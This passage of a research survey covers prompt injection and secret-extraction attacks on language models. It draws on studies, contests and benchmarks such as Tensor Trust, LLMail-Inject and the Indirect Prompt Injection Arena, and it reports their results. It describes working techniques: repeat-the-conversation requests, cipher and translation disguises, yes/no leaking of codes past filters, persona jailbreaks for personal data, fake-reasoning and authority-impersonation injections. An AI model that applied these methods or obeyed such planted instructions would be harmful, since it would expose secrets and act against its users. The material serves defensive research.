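Editing activations could act on such signals directly. Yu and colleagues used this approach to reduce attack success on Qwen 2.5 7B from 46% to 26% in one test without lowering its accuracy on ordinary tasks. However, directions learned from one source of outside text, such as tool output, worked poorly on others, such as stored memory. Edits can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. When Chowdhury and colleagues edited activations to counteract a role-play scenario, these refusals rose by 34 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and 87 on Gemma 2 9B.

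An axis measured in English may be less useful in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared persona directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity to the English direction was 0.92 for languages with plentiful training text and 0.71 for those with little. The direction was also about half as strong in the languages with little training text. An attacker might get past a cap calibrated in English by switching language, although the similarity figures don't measure how often this would work.

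Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the Assistant during coding conversations of up to 15 turns. But *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in much longer coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially from their usual identity and tone. A single reminder largely restored the intended manner. The study judged the models' replies and did not measure their activations, so it cannot show whether the models had moved along the Assistant Axis.

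Attackers would also adapt to any monitor. Yu and colleagues used mostly fixed attacks. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of theirs against the models, but the attacker never saw the detectors' scores. An attacker with a copy of an open-weight model could run the same probe and reword an injection until its score looked normal.

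## Experiments and public games on extracting secrets

Some attackers want hidden information rather than forbidden content. They may want the system prompt, a secret such as a password the developer put in the context (the sequence of tokens the model is reading), or personal data the model learned in training.

Direct injection can extract the system prompt and the password because both are in the same sequence as the attacker's message, and the model can repeat or describe anything in that sequence. Personal data from training is in the model's weights. Safety training is the main obstacle to extracting it, so the attacker needs a jailbreak, and even a successful jailbreak can't produce a fact the model never learned.

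### Recovering system prompts

Many companies build products on a model that anyone can rent, so the system prompt may be most of what they have added. A competitor who obtains it can copy the product. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) measured how easy it is to extract a system prompt, using prompts they already knew so that they could check the results. They used 500 machine-written instructions, 200 opening messages from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 153 role descriptions similar to real system prompts. Each text served as the secret prompt for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and nine open models.

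The attack consisted of five handwritten requests, mostly asking the model to repeat the conversation so far, and 100 paraphrases by GPT-4. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar. The attacker's guess counted as an exact success if it contained every sentence of the prompt, and as an approximate success if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order, even with other text between them. The table gives averages over the three sets of prompts for five of the models.

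| Model | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| Vicuna 1.3 33B | 69.0% | 93.5% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |

Alpaca had the lowest approximate extraction rate of all 11 models and Llama 2 70B the highest. Llama 2 and the GPT models mark the system prompt with its own role tag, but they still repeated it. None of the prompts told the model to keep them secret, so these rates apply to products with no defence.

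An attacker who doesn't know the prompt can't easily tell whether an extraction is real, because a model can invent plausible instructions. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by comparing the answers to different requests, since copies of a real text should agree with one another more than inventions do. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained, given the others. When the estimate was above 90%, the extraction was correct more than 90% of the time on most of the models they report in detail, and about 80% of the time on Alpaca.

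Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, asking for the prompt in several languages and translating the answers back into English. The answers agreed with one another and with most of a publicly available version of the prompt, but they all lacked the same three sentences and contained one extra sentence. They think Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the meantime. The model could also have left out the same sentences each time, and the answers would agree in either case.

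### Tests on models from early 2026

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, automated extraction with an agent that chooses among 28 tactics, half of them single messages and half spread over a conversation. The researchers designed the tactics by hand, and the agent learns which ones work on each target. It gives each tactic the score

*r* + √2 · √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *r* is the tactic's success rate so far, *n* is the number of times the agent has tried it, and *N* is the total number of attempts across all tactics. The second term is a bonus for tactics the agent has seldom tried. After ten attempts, for example, this bonus is about 2.1 for a tactic tried once and 0.96 for one tried five times.

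The paper reports 100% success on 41 commercial models, but it measures success by how similar the answers from different attempts were, not by their accuracy. The researchers rated 68% of the recovered texts as weak, containing little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines, and only 2% as word for word. Eleven of the models named the wrong developer. A company is unlikely to put a rival's name in its system prompt, so some of this text probably came from training. A model that has learned a standard description of itself could repeat it consistently and pass the test without having a hidden prompt.

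The evidence is stronger where the researchers could check the answers. On a scale where 1 means the closest match in meaning, the prompt they extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the one xAI had published. The prompt they extracted from Gemini CLI, a coding agent with public source code, scored 0.87. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disclosed its system prompt when simply asked. Its subagents, to which it delegates tasks, refused at first, but disclosed theirs after Claude Code used extraction tactics on them at the researchers' instruction.

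Zheng and colleagues then gave four models system prompts of their own and compared three levels of defence. The simple defence was an instruction not to reveal the prompt, and the detailed one described the known tactics and how to respond to them. The table shows how closely the extracted text matched the true prompt.

| Model | No defence | Simple | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
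| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |

An instruction to keep the prompt secret made little difference on average, and the detailed defence lowered the score by 18%. These scores are hard to convert into an amount of leaked information. System prompts for similar products would have much in common, so someone who had never seen the prompt might score well by guessing. The experiment doesn't include such a guess for comparison. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) proposes a more practical measure, "adversarial utility", or how much the extracted text helps with a later attack. For example, a list of the exceptions to a model's rules would help someone write a jailbreak even if the wording was wrong.

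### Role-play and personal data

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, used a persona prompt to look for personal data in the model's weights. They gave ChatGPT people's names and asked for their email addresses. The people were Enron employees whose addresses appear often in a public archive of the company's emails, people whose non-Enron addresses appear rarely in the archive, and university professors.

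The researchers asked ChatGPT for the address directly, then with the Developer Mode prompt. Their third method, the multi-step attack, began with the same prompt, followed by a forged reply in which ChatGPT accepted the role. They then asked for the address and invited ChatGPT to guess if it didn't know. The table counts one reply per person.

| Method | Enron employees (88) | Rare addresses (100) | Professors (50) |
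|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0 answers | 1 answer, 0 correct | 1 answer, 0 correct |
| Developer Mode | 46 answers, 26 correct | 50 answers, 0 correct | 10 answers, 2 correct |
| Multi-step | 85 answers, 37 correct | 97 answers, 0 correct | 48 answers, 2 correct |

With the multi-step attack, taking the most common of five answers raised the number of correct Enron addresses to 52.

Role-play overcame the refusals, but most of the new answers were wrong. Even the correct ones are weak evidence that ChatGPT had memorised the addresses, because most Enron addresses consist of a first name, a last name and the company's domain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could guess them from this pattern. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, and ChatGPT got none of them completely right. The best evidence of memorisation is a single case in which it reproduced a long Enron email word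 for word.

Microsoft's New Bing, which combined a ChatGPT model with web search, gave the correct address for 47 of the 50 professors when asked directly. It apparently found the addresses on public web pages rather than extracting them from training data, though this could still save a spammer time. The ChatGPT results are from 2023 and show how a persona can help with extraction, not how much personal data current models reveal.

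### Four games

Public games can collect far more attacks than a research team could write. Most of these games check success automatically, because the player either obtains the secret or doesn't.

| Game | Attacker's goal | Who wrote the defences | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | A fixed phrase or a hidden key | Organisers | Over 600,000 prompts |
| Tensor Trust | The words "access granted" | Other players | 126,808 attacks |
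| SaTML 2024 | A six-character secret | Competing teams | 137,063 chats |
| Gandalf experiment | A password | Organisers | 279,675 prompts |

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with more than 2,800 participants and $37,500 in prizes. Players put text into ten prepared prompts, such as one for a translation bot, and chose one of three models to attack. They solved nine of the challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

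In the practice area, 7.7% of prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of those that players submitted for scoring. The attack success rate therefore depends heavily on which attempts are counted. One challenge contained a key that the model was instructed not to reveal. Several teams obtained it by typing only the kind of label that normally comes before a key, because the model's most likely continuation was the key.

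Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) built Tensor Trust, a game that simulates a bank. Each player writes a defence around a secret access code, and GPT-3.5 Turbo must grant access to anyone who enters the code and refuse everyone else. Other players can steal money by getting the model to reveal the code or to grant access without it. The 46,457 defences often contained the code itself, so attackers could extract it and then log in normally.

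Successful attacks spread quickly because players could study the ones used against their own accounts. One popular attack replaced the developer's rule by giving the model the persona of a sentient door with a new access code. Toyer and colleagues also tried different role tags for the defence and the attack, but no arrangement was clearly better than the one in the game.

The 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, allowed stronger defences. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that 163 teams registered. A defence could combine a system prompt, a program that edited the output and a second language model that checked it. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted, after checking that the model could still answer ordinary questions. Attackers could practise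 freely against each defence with random secrets, but in the scored round they lost points for every chat and had ten guesses at each secret.

Attackers broke every defence at least once, although only 4% of chats succeeded. The three winning defences all put false secrets in the system prompt. Attackers responded by collecting the false secrets and telling the model to ignore them. Longer conversations also helped. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of successful chats but only 6% of unsuccessful ones.

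### The cost of a defence to ordinary users

Gandalf is an online game by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a password from a model whose defences become stronger at each level. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues ran an experiment on it with 15,448 users in October and November 2024 (*Gandalf the Red*, 2025). They randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three setups (a general chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot limited to certain topics). They also randomised the order of the middle levels.

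A defence that blocks every message is secure but useless, so the researchers combined security and usefulness in one score:

*V* = (1 − λ)*Q* + λ*R*

In the main analysis, *Q* is the share of attackers who never succeed, and *R* is the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer sets λ, the weight given to usefulness, from 0 to 1. In a hypothetical example, a strict defence stops 90% of attackers but leaves only 80% of ordinary sessions undisturbed, while a milder one stops 70% and leaves 98% undisturbed. With λ at 0.5, the strict defence scores 0.85 and the milder one 0.84. With λ at 0.8, the milder defence is clearly better, scoring 0.92 against 0.82.

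To measure how much the defences hindered legitimate users, Pfister and colleagues sent the defended models 1,000 ordinary chatbot requests and 60 harmless requests that they had written to resemble attacks. Most defences blocked very different shares of the two sets. A developer therefore needs requests from the product's own users to know how much a defence will hinder them. Defences in the system prompt also made answers shorter and changed their content even when they blocked nothing. Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, but a count of refusals would miss these changes.

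The last level combined a strict system prompt, a search for forbidden text and a check by a second model. Only 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who reached it beat it, depending on the type of application, even though all of them had already beaten each of the three defences separately. Players also solved fewer levels on average against the summariser and the topic-limited chatbot than against the general one.

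Ending a session after three flagged messages would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all of these defences. This figure comes from sessions without such a limit, and players who knew about one might have been more careful. Outside the game, an attacker might also open a new account.

The games show what large numbers of inventive people can do under fixed rules. Their players know that a secret exists and risk nothing by failing. A real attacker may not know whether there is anything to find, may fear being caught, and may give up when an easier target is available. An attacker with more at stake may persist much longer than a player would. The scoring also shapes the attacks, since HackAPrompt rewarded short prompts and the SaTML contest rewarded using few chats. The games are therefore good evidence that a defence can fail, but not of how often real attackers will try to break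 it.

### Why blocking the exact text is not enough

A developer might try to protect a secret with a filter that blocks any output containing it. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the output shared five consecutive words with the system prompt. This filter reduced their original attack's success rate to 0% on the three models they mention, including GPT-4.

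They then asked models to disguise the output by putting a symbol between words or using a simple cipher. The filter still stopped almost every attack on Alpaca 7B, but the approximate success rate was 35% on Vicuna 33B and 68–80% on Llama 2 70B, depending on the set of prompts. The weaker models were safer mainly because they were worse at following instructions. Translation can also get around defences. A request in Japanese extracted Bing Chat's prompt when the same request in English failed.

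A better filter could recognise these disguises, but a secret can leak without appearing in any form. Suppose a model has a four-digit code in its context and a filter blocks every output that contains a digit. The attacker asks whether the code is 5000 or higher, and the model truthfully answers "yes" or "no", which the filter allows. That answer cuts the 10,000 possible codes to 5,000, and each further question roughly halves the number that remain. Fourteen answers are always enough, because they can distinguish 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 codes, while thirteen can distinguish only 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192.

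The method also works for longer secrets. A six-character secret made of digits and upper- and lower-case letters has about 57 billion possible values, but 36 answers can identify it. Mistakes by the model would slow the attacker down. If each answer is correct 90% of the time, the chance that 14 answers are all correct is 23%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 67%, provided the mistakes are independent.

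Players in the games used similar methods. Some Tensor Trust attackers entered the right code immediately after a reply that only hinted at it. In the SaTML contest, one team had the model represent each character by repeating a word, and the number of repetitions showed whether the character was a digit, a small letter or a capital. This preserved the distinction even when a filter changed the capitalisation. Some filters responded differently when the output contained the true secret, so attackers could check a guess without using up a scored attempt.

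Even ordinary answers can reveal a system prompt, because the prompt affects all of them. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* describes an earlier method, output2prompt, that reconstructs the prompt from a model's responses to a fixed set of inputs. A developer can't block all such evidence, because a prompt that had no effect on the responses would be pointless.

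### Keeping secrets out of the context

Developers should keep a secret out of the model's context whenever the model can do its job without it. If a customer must enter a code, ordinary software can check it and pass the model only the result. If an agent needs a password to use another service, the software can add the password after the model has chosen the action. The model then has no secret to reveal, although an attacker may still be able to make it misuse its access to the service.

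The system prompt has to be in the context, so developers should write it assuming that users will read it. They can still ask the model not to repeat it, but nothing important should depend on the model following that instruction.

Some private data must also be in the model's context because the task requires it. An assistant can't summarise an inbox without the emails, and a customer service bot may need a customer's order history. The developer can limit the damage by having ordinary software load only the records that the current user is allowed to see. A direct injection can then expose only data the user could already obtain. This doesn't protect users from an indirect injection in one of their emails.

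Changing the context cannot remove personal data from a model's weights. The most reliable protection is for the developer to remove the data before training.

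## Tests of indirect injection against agents

The password games tested what a model would reveal to its user. Researchers use simulated inboxes, shops and code repositories to study what text from a third party can make an agent do. In these simulations, an agent can leak a file or cancel an appointment without harming anyone.

### How a test is built

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant calls a tool that returns the contents of the inbox. One message looks like marketing but contains a planted instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. After the run, software searches the assistant's tool calls for that action and records whether the attack succeeded.

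A good test also records whether the agent did what the user asked. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested a strict defence called CaMeL, using policies they had written for it. Attacks succeeded in 1.3% of runs, but the agents completed only 13.3% of users' tasks when there was no attack. An agent can also complete the user's task and still be compromised. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, found that GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but their judge found that the attack had compromised it in 26.3%.

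InjecAgent, an early benchmark from 2024, covers only a single simulated tool call. AgentDojo, from the same year, lets an agent work through several steps with tools for email, banking, calendars and shopping. Its simulated environment changes as the agent acts, and separate checks test whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task.

The attacks in such benchmarks mostly follow fixed templates, and recent models have learned to resist them. GPT-5 followed at most 0.2% of the injections in one set of agent benchmarks, and Meta's SecAlign, a model trained against injection, stayed below 5% on AgentDojo. A low score can mean that a model resists injection in general or only that it recognises familiar wording. Contests help to distinguish the two because their participants keep inventing new attacks.

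### One email against an assistant

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Each attack was a single email, which succeeded if it made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address without the user's permission. At the hardest level, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the inbox. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which stages each email had passed, but never saw the assistant's reply.

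In the first phase, which ended in February 2025, they submitted about 371,000 emails:

| Stage | Emails that got this far |
|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | 362,000 |
| No detector flagged it | 180,000 |
| The assistant sent something | 7,200 |
| The address was right | 6,100 |
| The content was right too | 3,000 |

Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded. About 19% of the emails that detectors flagged got the assistant to call its sending tool, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. Wording forceful enough to change the assistant's behavior apparently also makes an attack easier to detect.

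The 1% figure is a poor measure of how hard a defence is to beat, because one team might send hundreds of failed emails before finding one that works. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded. At the hardest level with GPT-4o mini, 60% of the teams that tried beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model acting as a judge, and 17% beat all the defences combined. In a second phase with stronger defences, no team beat the full combination on GPT-4o mini. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so it is unclear which change helped.

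They later replayed contest attacks on models that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on the 70B version of SecAlign, and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. These success rates are far higher than those for the same models on the template benchmarks. The tasks differed as well as the attacks, so human inventiveness may not explain the whole gap, but a near-zero attack success rate on the benchmarks did not mean a near-zero rate against emails crafted by people.

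### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which covered more models and more kinds of agent. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted the contest, which offered $40,000 in prizes. Anthropic proposed it, and OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios.

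Participants chose a scenario and a model whose name the organisers had hidden. They filled in one part of a document that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a product review, a code comment or an advert on a web page. The agent had one turn to respond and could call several tools in that turn. Eighteen scenarios used ordinary tools, 15 used coding agents, and eight used agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

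Excluding four pilot scenarios, success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 remaining scenarios and Opus in 13. Across all models, attacks succeeded most often in ordinary tool use (4.8%), followed by screen use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%), but Gemini's rate for screen use was 16.2%.

These rates divide successes by all attempts, including trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. The overall rate is 3.2% by that measure, but it would be 12.8% if only the 67,634 submitted attacks were counted.

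### Hiding the attack from the user

In 34 of the contest's 41 scenarios, an attack had to stay hidden from the user. Many users read only an agent's final reply, and if it mentions a strange instruction and what the agent did about it, they may still be able to cancel a payment or change a password. A language model scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it revealed the injection, and the attack had to score above 7 on each one.

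This requirement makes the headline rates lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge of its response, which gives the 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions passed the judge, so its 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. The harmful-action rates are more relevant to someone mainly worried about a stolen file, since the theft succeeds whether or not the agent's response discloses it.

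### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, much less often than on its predecessor.

The direction of transfer matters more than the averages. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. An attacker who can break the most resistant model can therefore probably break others with the same text. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will make it look safer than it is.

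Some attacks needed hardly any changes between scenarios. In one template, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented the injected text as the control panel. The researchers found 63 nearly identical versions of this template, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Across the whole contest, fake reasoning had the highest success rate of any tactic, at 4.3%. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models treat text resembling their own thoughts as authoritative. However, the margin over other tactics was small, and most attempts combined several.

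### Whether the Arena rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. Participants could read the conversation before writing the attack, knew which action to aim for, and got immediate feedback, all of which an outside attacker would usually lack. The organisers also asked providers to switch off the filters that normally protect some of the models.

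This is mostly a good reason not to read 8.5% as the share of malicious web pages that would hijack a real agent, but it does not make the figure a strict bound. The average includes clumsy attempts by beginners, and the concealment rule excludes some attacks that did real damage. An expert who spent months on one product might do better than the average contestant. So might an attacker who could respond to the agent over several turns, which the rules did not allow.

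### What happens when an attacker tries again

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the attacker's overall chance passes 50% at the first whole number of attempts above

log(0.5) / log(1 − *p*)

On this calculation, an attacker with a success rate of 0.5% per attempt would need 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, eight attempts would be enough. The lower rate is that of the most resistant model in the Arena, and an attacker could make 139 attempts in an afternoon.

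The calculation does not fit the contest data, because the attempts were neither equally likely to succeed nor independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or around 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, a scenario would have about a 20% chance of remaining unbroken after 324 attempts, so roughly seven of the 37 should have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Successes were concentrated in scenarios where someone had found a working method, which participants then reused.

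As an extreme example, suppose 5% of attack texts work one time in ten and the rest never work, so the average success rate is 0.5%. An attacker with a working text has a better than 50% chance of getting in within seven attempts. If each attacker repeats one randomly chosen text 139 times, only about 5% of them will get in, whereas about half would if every text worked at the average rate.

Attack success rates flatten in the same way over repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% after ten, close to the measured figure, but to over 99% after 100.

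Repeating attacks is less effective than the simple formula predicts, but 63% is still a high rate, and an attacker who learns from failures can do better than one who draws from a fixed pool. A pooled rate can't predict how long either attacker will take to succeed. To predict that, testers have to report success after a stated number of attempts on the same target.

### Developers' own figures

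Some developers now publish figures of that kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5. In July 2026, Anthropic reported these chances of an attacker succeeding within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
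| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, which summarises another outlet's account of the card, the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and screen use. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI testing institutes after its models had nearly saturated an older benchmark.

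Anthropic thus helped to create the test, published the comparison and had the best result. The involvement of its partners makes the result more credible than that of a purely internal test, and small choices in the scoring can't easily explain a tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Arena's transfer results suggest that if people wrote most of the fixed set of attacks against older or weaker models, the newest model would look safer than it would against people attacking it directly. Gray Swan also gives each developer the Arena attacks that worked on its own models, and training on them could improve a model's score on similar attacks more than its resistance to unfamiliar ones.

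The setting and the safeguards can affect the attack success rate as much as the choice of model. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that when Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, adapted its attacks to Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Both rates are well above the same model's 0.5% on the other benchmark. Anthropic also had professional attackers test browser agents in 129 web environments held out from training.

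The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 had a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. The article describes near-immunity in Anthropic's own software, so safeguards around the model may have contributed. The result is excellent, but 129 scenarios can't establish immunity. Even if they were a random sample of the situations a browser agent will meet, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with observing no successes, at the 95% confidence level. People's browsing also changes over time, so no sample taken in advance can represent it fully.

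All these comparisons date from July 2026 or earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since then, and a model's card doesn't provide evidence about its successor.

### Longer jobs at the command line

The Arena gave its agents one turn, but a coding agent may work for many steps and read dozens of files. INFUSE tests coding agents on 40 multi-step jobs, such as fixing a bug or deploying an application. The agent works inside an isolated container and issues one command at a time, for example to read a file, install a package or contact a server. The researchers wrote 56 attacks, with aims such as stealing a login key or creating an administrator account, and planted them in places like file names, configuration files and terminal output.

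The tests covered 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 of them without any defence. Without defences, the average attack success rate across models was 19.6% according to a language model judge and 15.4% according to software that checked for concrete effects, such as a changed password file. No model had an explicit refusal rate above 1%.

The two scores sometimes rank models differently. GPT-5.4 scored 12.6% with the judge and 19.6% with the software. The judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed only moderately with human labels and tended to miss compromises, so its figures are probably too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest judged rate, 3.2%, but many of its runs ended early because they hit a spending limit, and a run that ends before the agent reaches the planted text is not evidence of resistance.

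Results also depend on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 successful attack runs and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model and the attack the same. Only 102 (22%) worked again. They attribute the drop to the change of tool, but some of it may be chance. Because they repeated only successful runs, the success rate was likely to fall on any repetition, and in the Arena an attack sometimes failed when the researchers reran it on the same model in the same scenario.

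The researchers also tried a few defences on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. Adding explicit warnings about injection to the prompt cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. With two general safety classifiers built to screen chat messages, the success rate was about 44%. The attacks were fixed in advance, so they were not worded to get around the warnings.

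### Altering the task instead of replacing it

In the tests so far, the attacker mostly wants the agent to do something extra. A dishonest customer may only want it to do the user's task slightly wrong. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon built 90 cases of this kind, which they call task tampering. In one, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a false statement supporting a refund of $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a rule that checks which tools it uses won't detect the tampering.

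The researchers wrote separate attacks for six of the ways the planted text can support the higher amount. The table gives average success rates across five models, first without a defence and then with DRIFT's isolator, a program that removes suspicious passages before the agent reads them.

| What the text targets | Example in the refund case | No defence | Isolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | A request for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
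| The rule for deciding | A policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will cause a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | The listed amount leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The isolator stopped most attacks that targeted the goal, the kind that most earlier benchmarks test. It was much weaker against false statements of fact, which look like the ordinary contents of a dispute. Progent, a defence that restricts the tool calls an agent may make, hardly helped, with an average of 15.4% compared with 17.0% for no defence.

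These cases are easier in one respect than the forged approvals that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian studied, which could look identical to genuine ones. Here, the user always specifies which record or procedure settles the matter, so an agent that pays the buyer's figure has ignored information it had. Real users often leave this out, and an agent might then make more mistakes, though it would be unfair to blame the model for some of them.

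### Long documents

Most benchmark injections are surrounded by a few hundred tokens of text, while a research paper can exceed 10,000 tokens. This length may affect how easily an attack succeeds. In the email contest, GPT-4o mini was hardest to attack when the assistant read only two emails, and easier when it read ten.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in long papers, CVs, code reviews and email threads. The models read each document in one pass and had no tools, so the benchmark measures whether planted text can distort a judgement, for example by getting a weak paper a high rating. The most effective handwritten attack impersonated someone in charge, such as the conference organisers or a hiring manager. On GPT-4.1 it succeeded for 98% of CVs and 68% of email threads, whereas adding the instruction alone worked for 18% of CVs and no email threads. Averaged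 over the four tasks, impersonation succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, which gave the answer the attacker wanted 8% of the time without any injection.

The 8B version of SecAlign followed the attack in 78% of cases on LongPIBench, but almost never on three shorter benchmarks. The paper says this comparison uses the same attack throughout, an older mixture of tricks, but its LongPIBench averages match its own results for impersonation. Some of the difference may therefore come from a better attack. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of harmless text and found that length had an effect of its own, though they can't say whether the extra text dilutes the defence or the position of the instruction matters more.

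### Whether more capable models resist better

A more capable model might be better at recognizing whose instructions to follow, but also better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. In the Arena, models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, had slightly lower attack success rates (correlation −0.31). With 13 models, this result is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation (about −0.74) to a weak positive one (about 0.29), so it is weak evidence of any relationship. INFUSE reports a similar correlation, −0.28, using a different test of knowledge.

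Larger models are not consistently more resistant than smaller ones in the same family. In the Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), which did better than Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). But INFUSE has several counterexamples to this pattern. GPT-5 followed injections about three times as often as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano (26.3% against 8.4%), and the largest of the Qwen models was the most vulnerable.

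Low attack success rates for weak models can be misleading, because a model needs skill to carry out some attacks. In INFUSE, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 17.5% of its tasks when not under attack, and an agent that can't finish the user's task may also fail at the attacker's. The weakest models in the prompt extraction tests resisted requests for disguised output for much the same reason. INFUSE's judge gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a score of 16.8%, while its software checks gave 7.5%, a gap one would expect if the model often tried to obey the attacker and failed.

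Reasoning may help models resist injection. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, followed 30% of the Arena's replayed attacks with reasoning switched on and 35% with it off. The difference is small and may not hold for other models.

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate of injection within 15 attempts hardly changed, from 20.8% to 20.0%, while between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 it fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. General progress alone would not explain why only one company's models improved so much, so the difference probably lies in how each company trains against injection. Dziemian and colleagues reach the same view from the Arena, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but attacks succeeded against them at rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. A company choosing a model for an agent should therefore look for injection tests in the setting where it will use the agent, rather than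 rely on a high score for general ability.

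## Attacks on deployed products and instructions planted on the web

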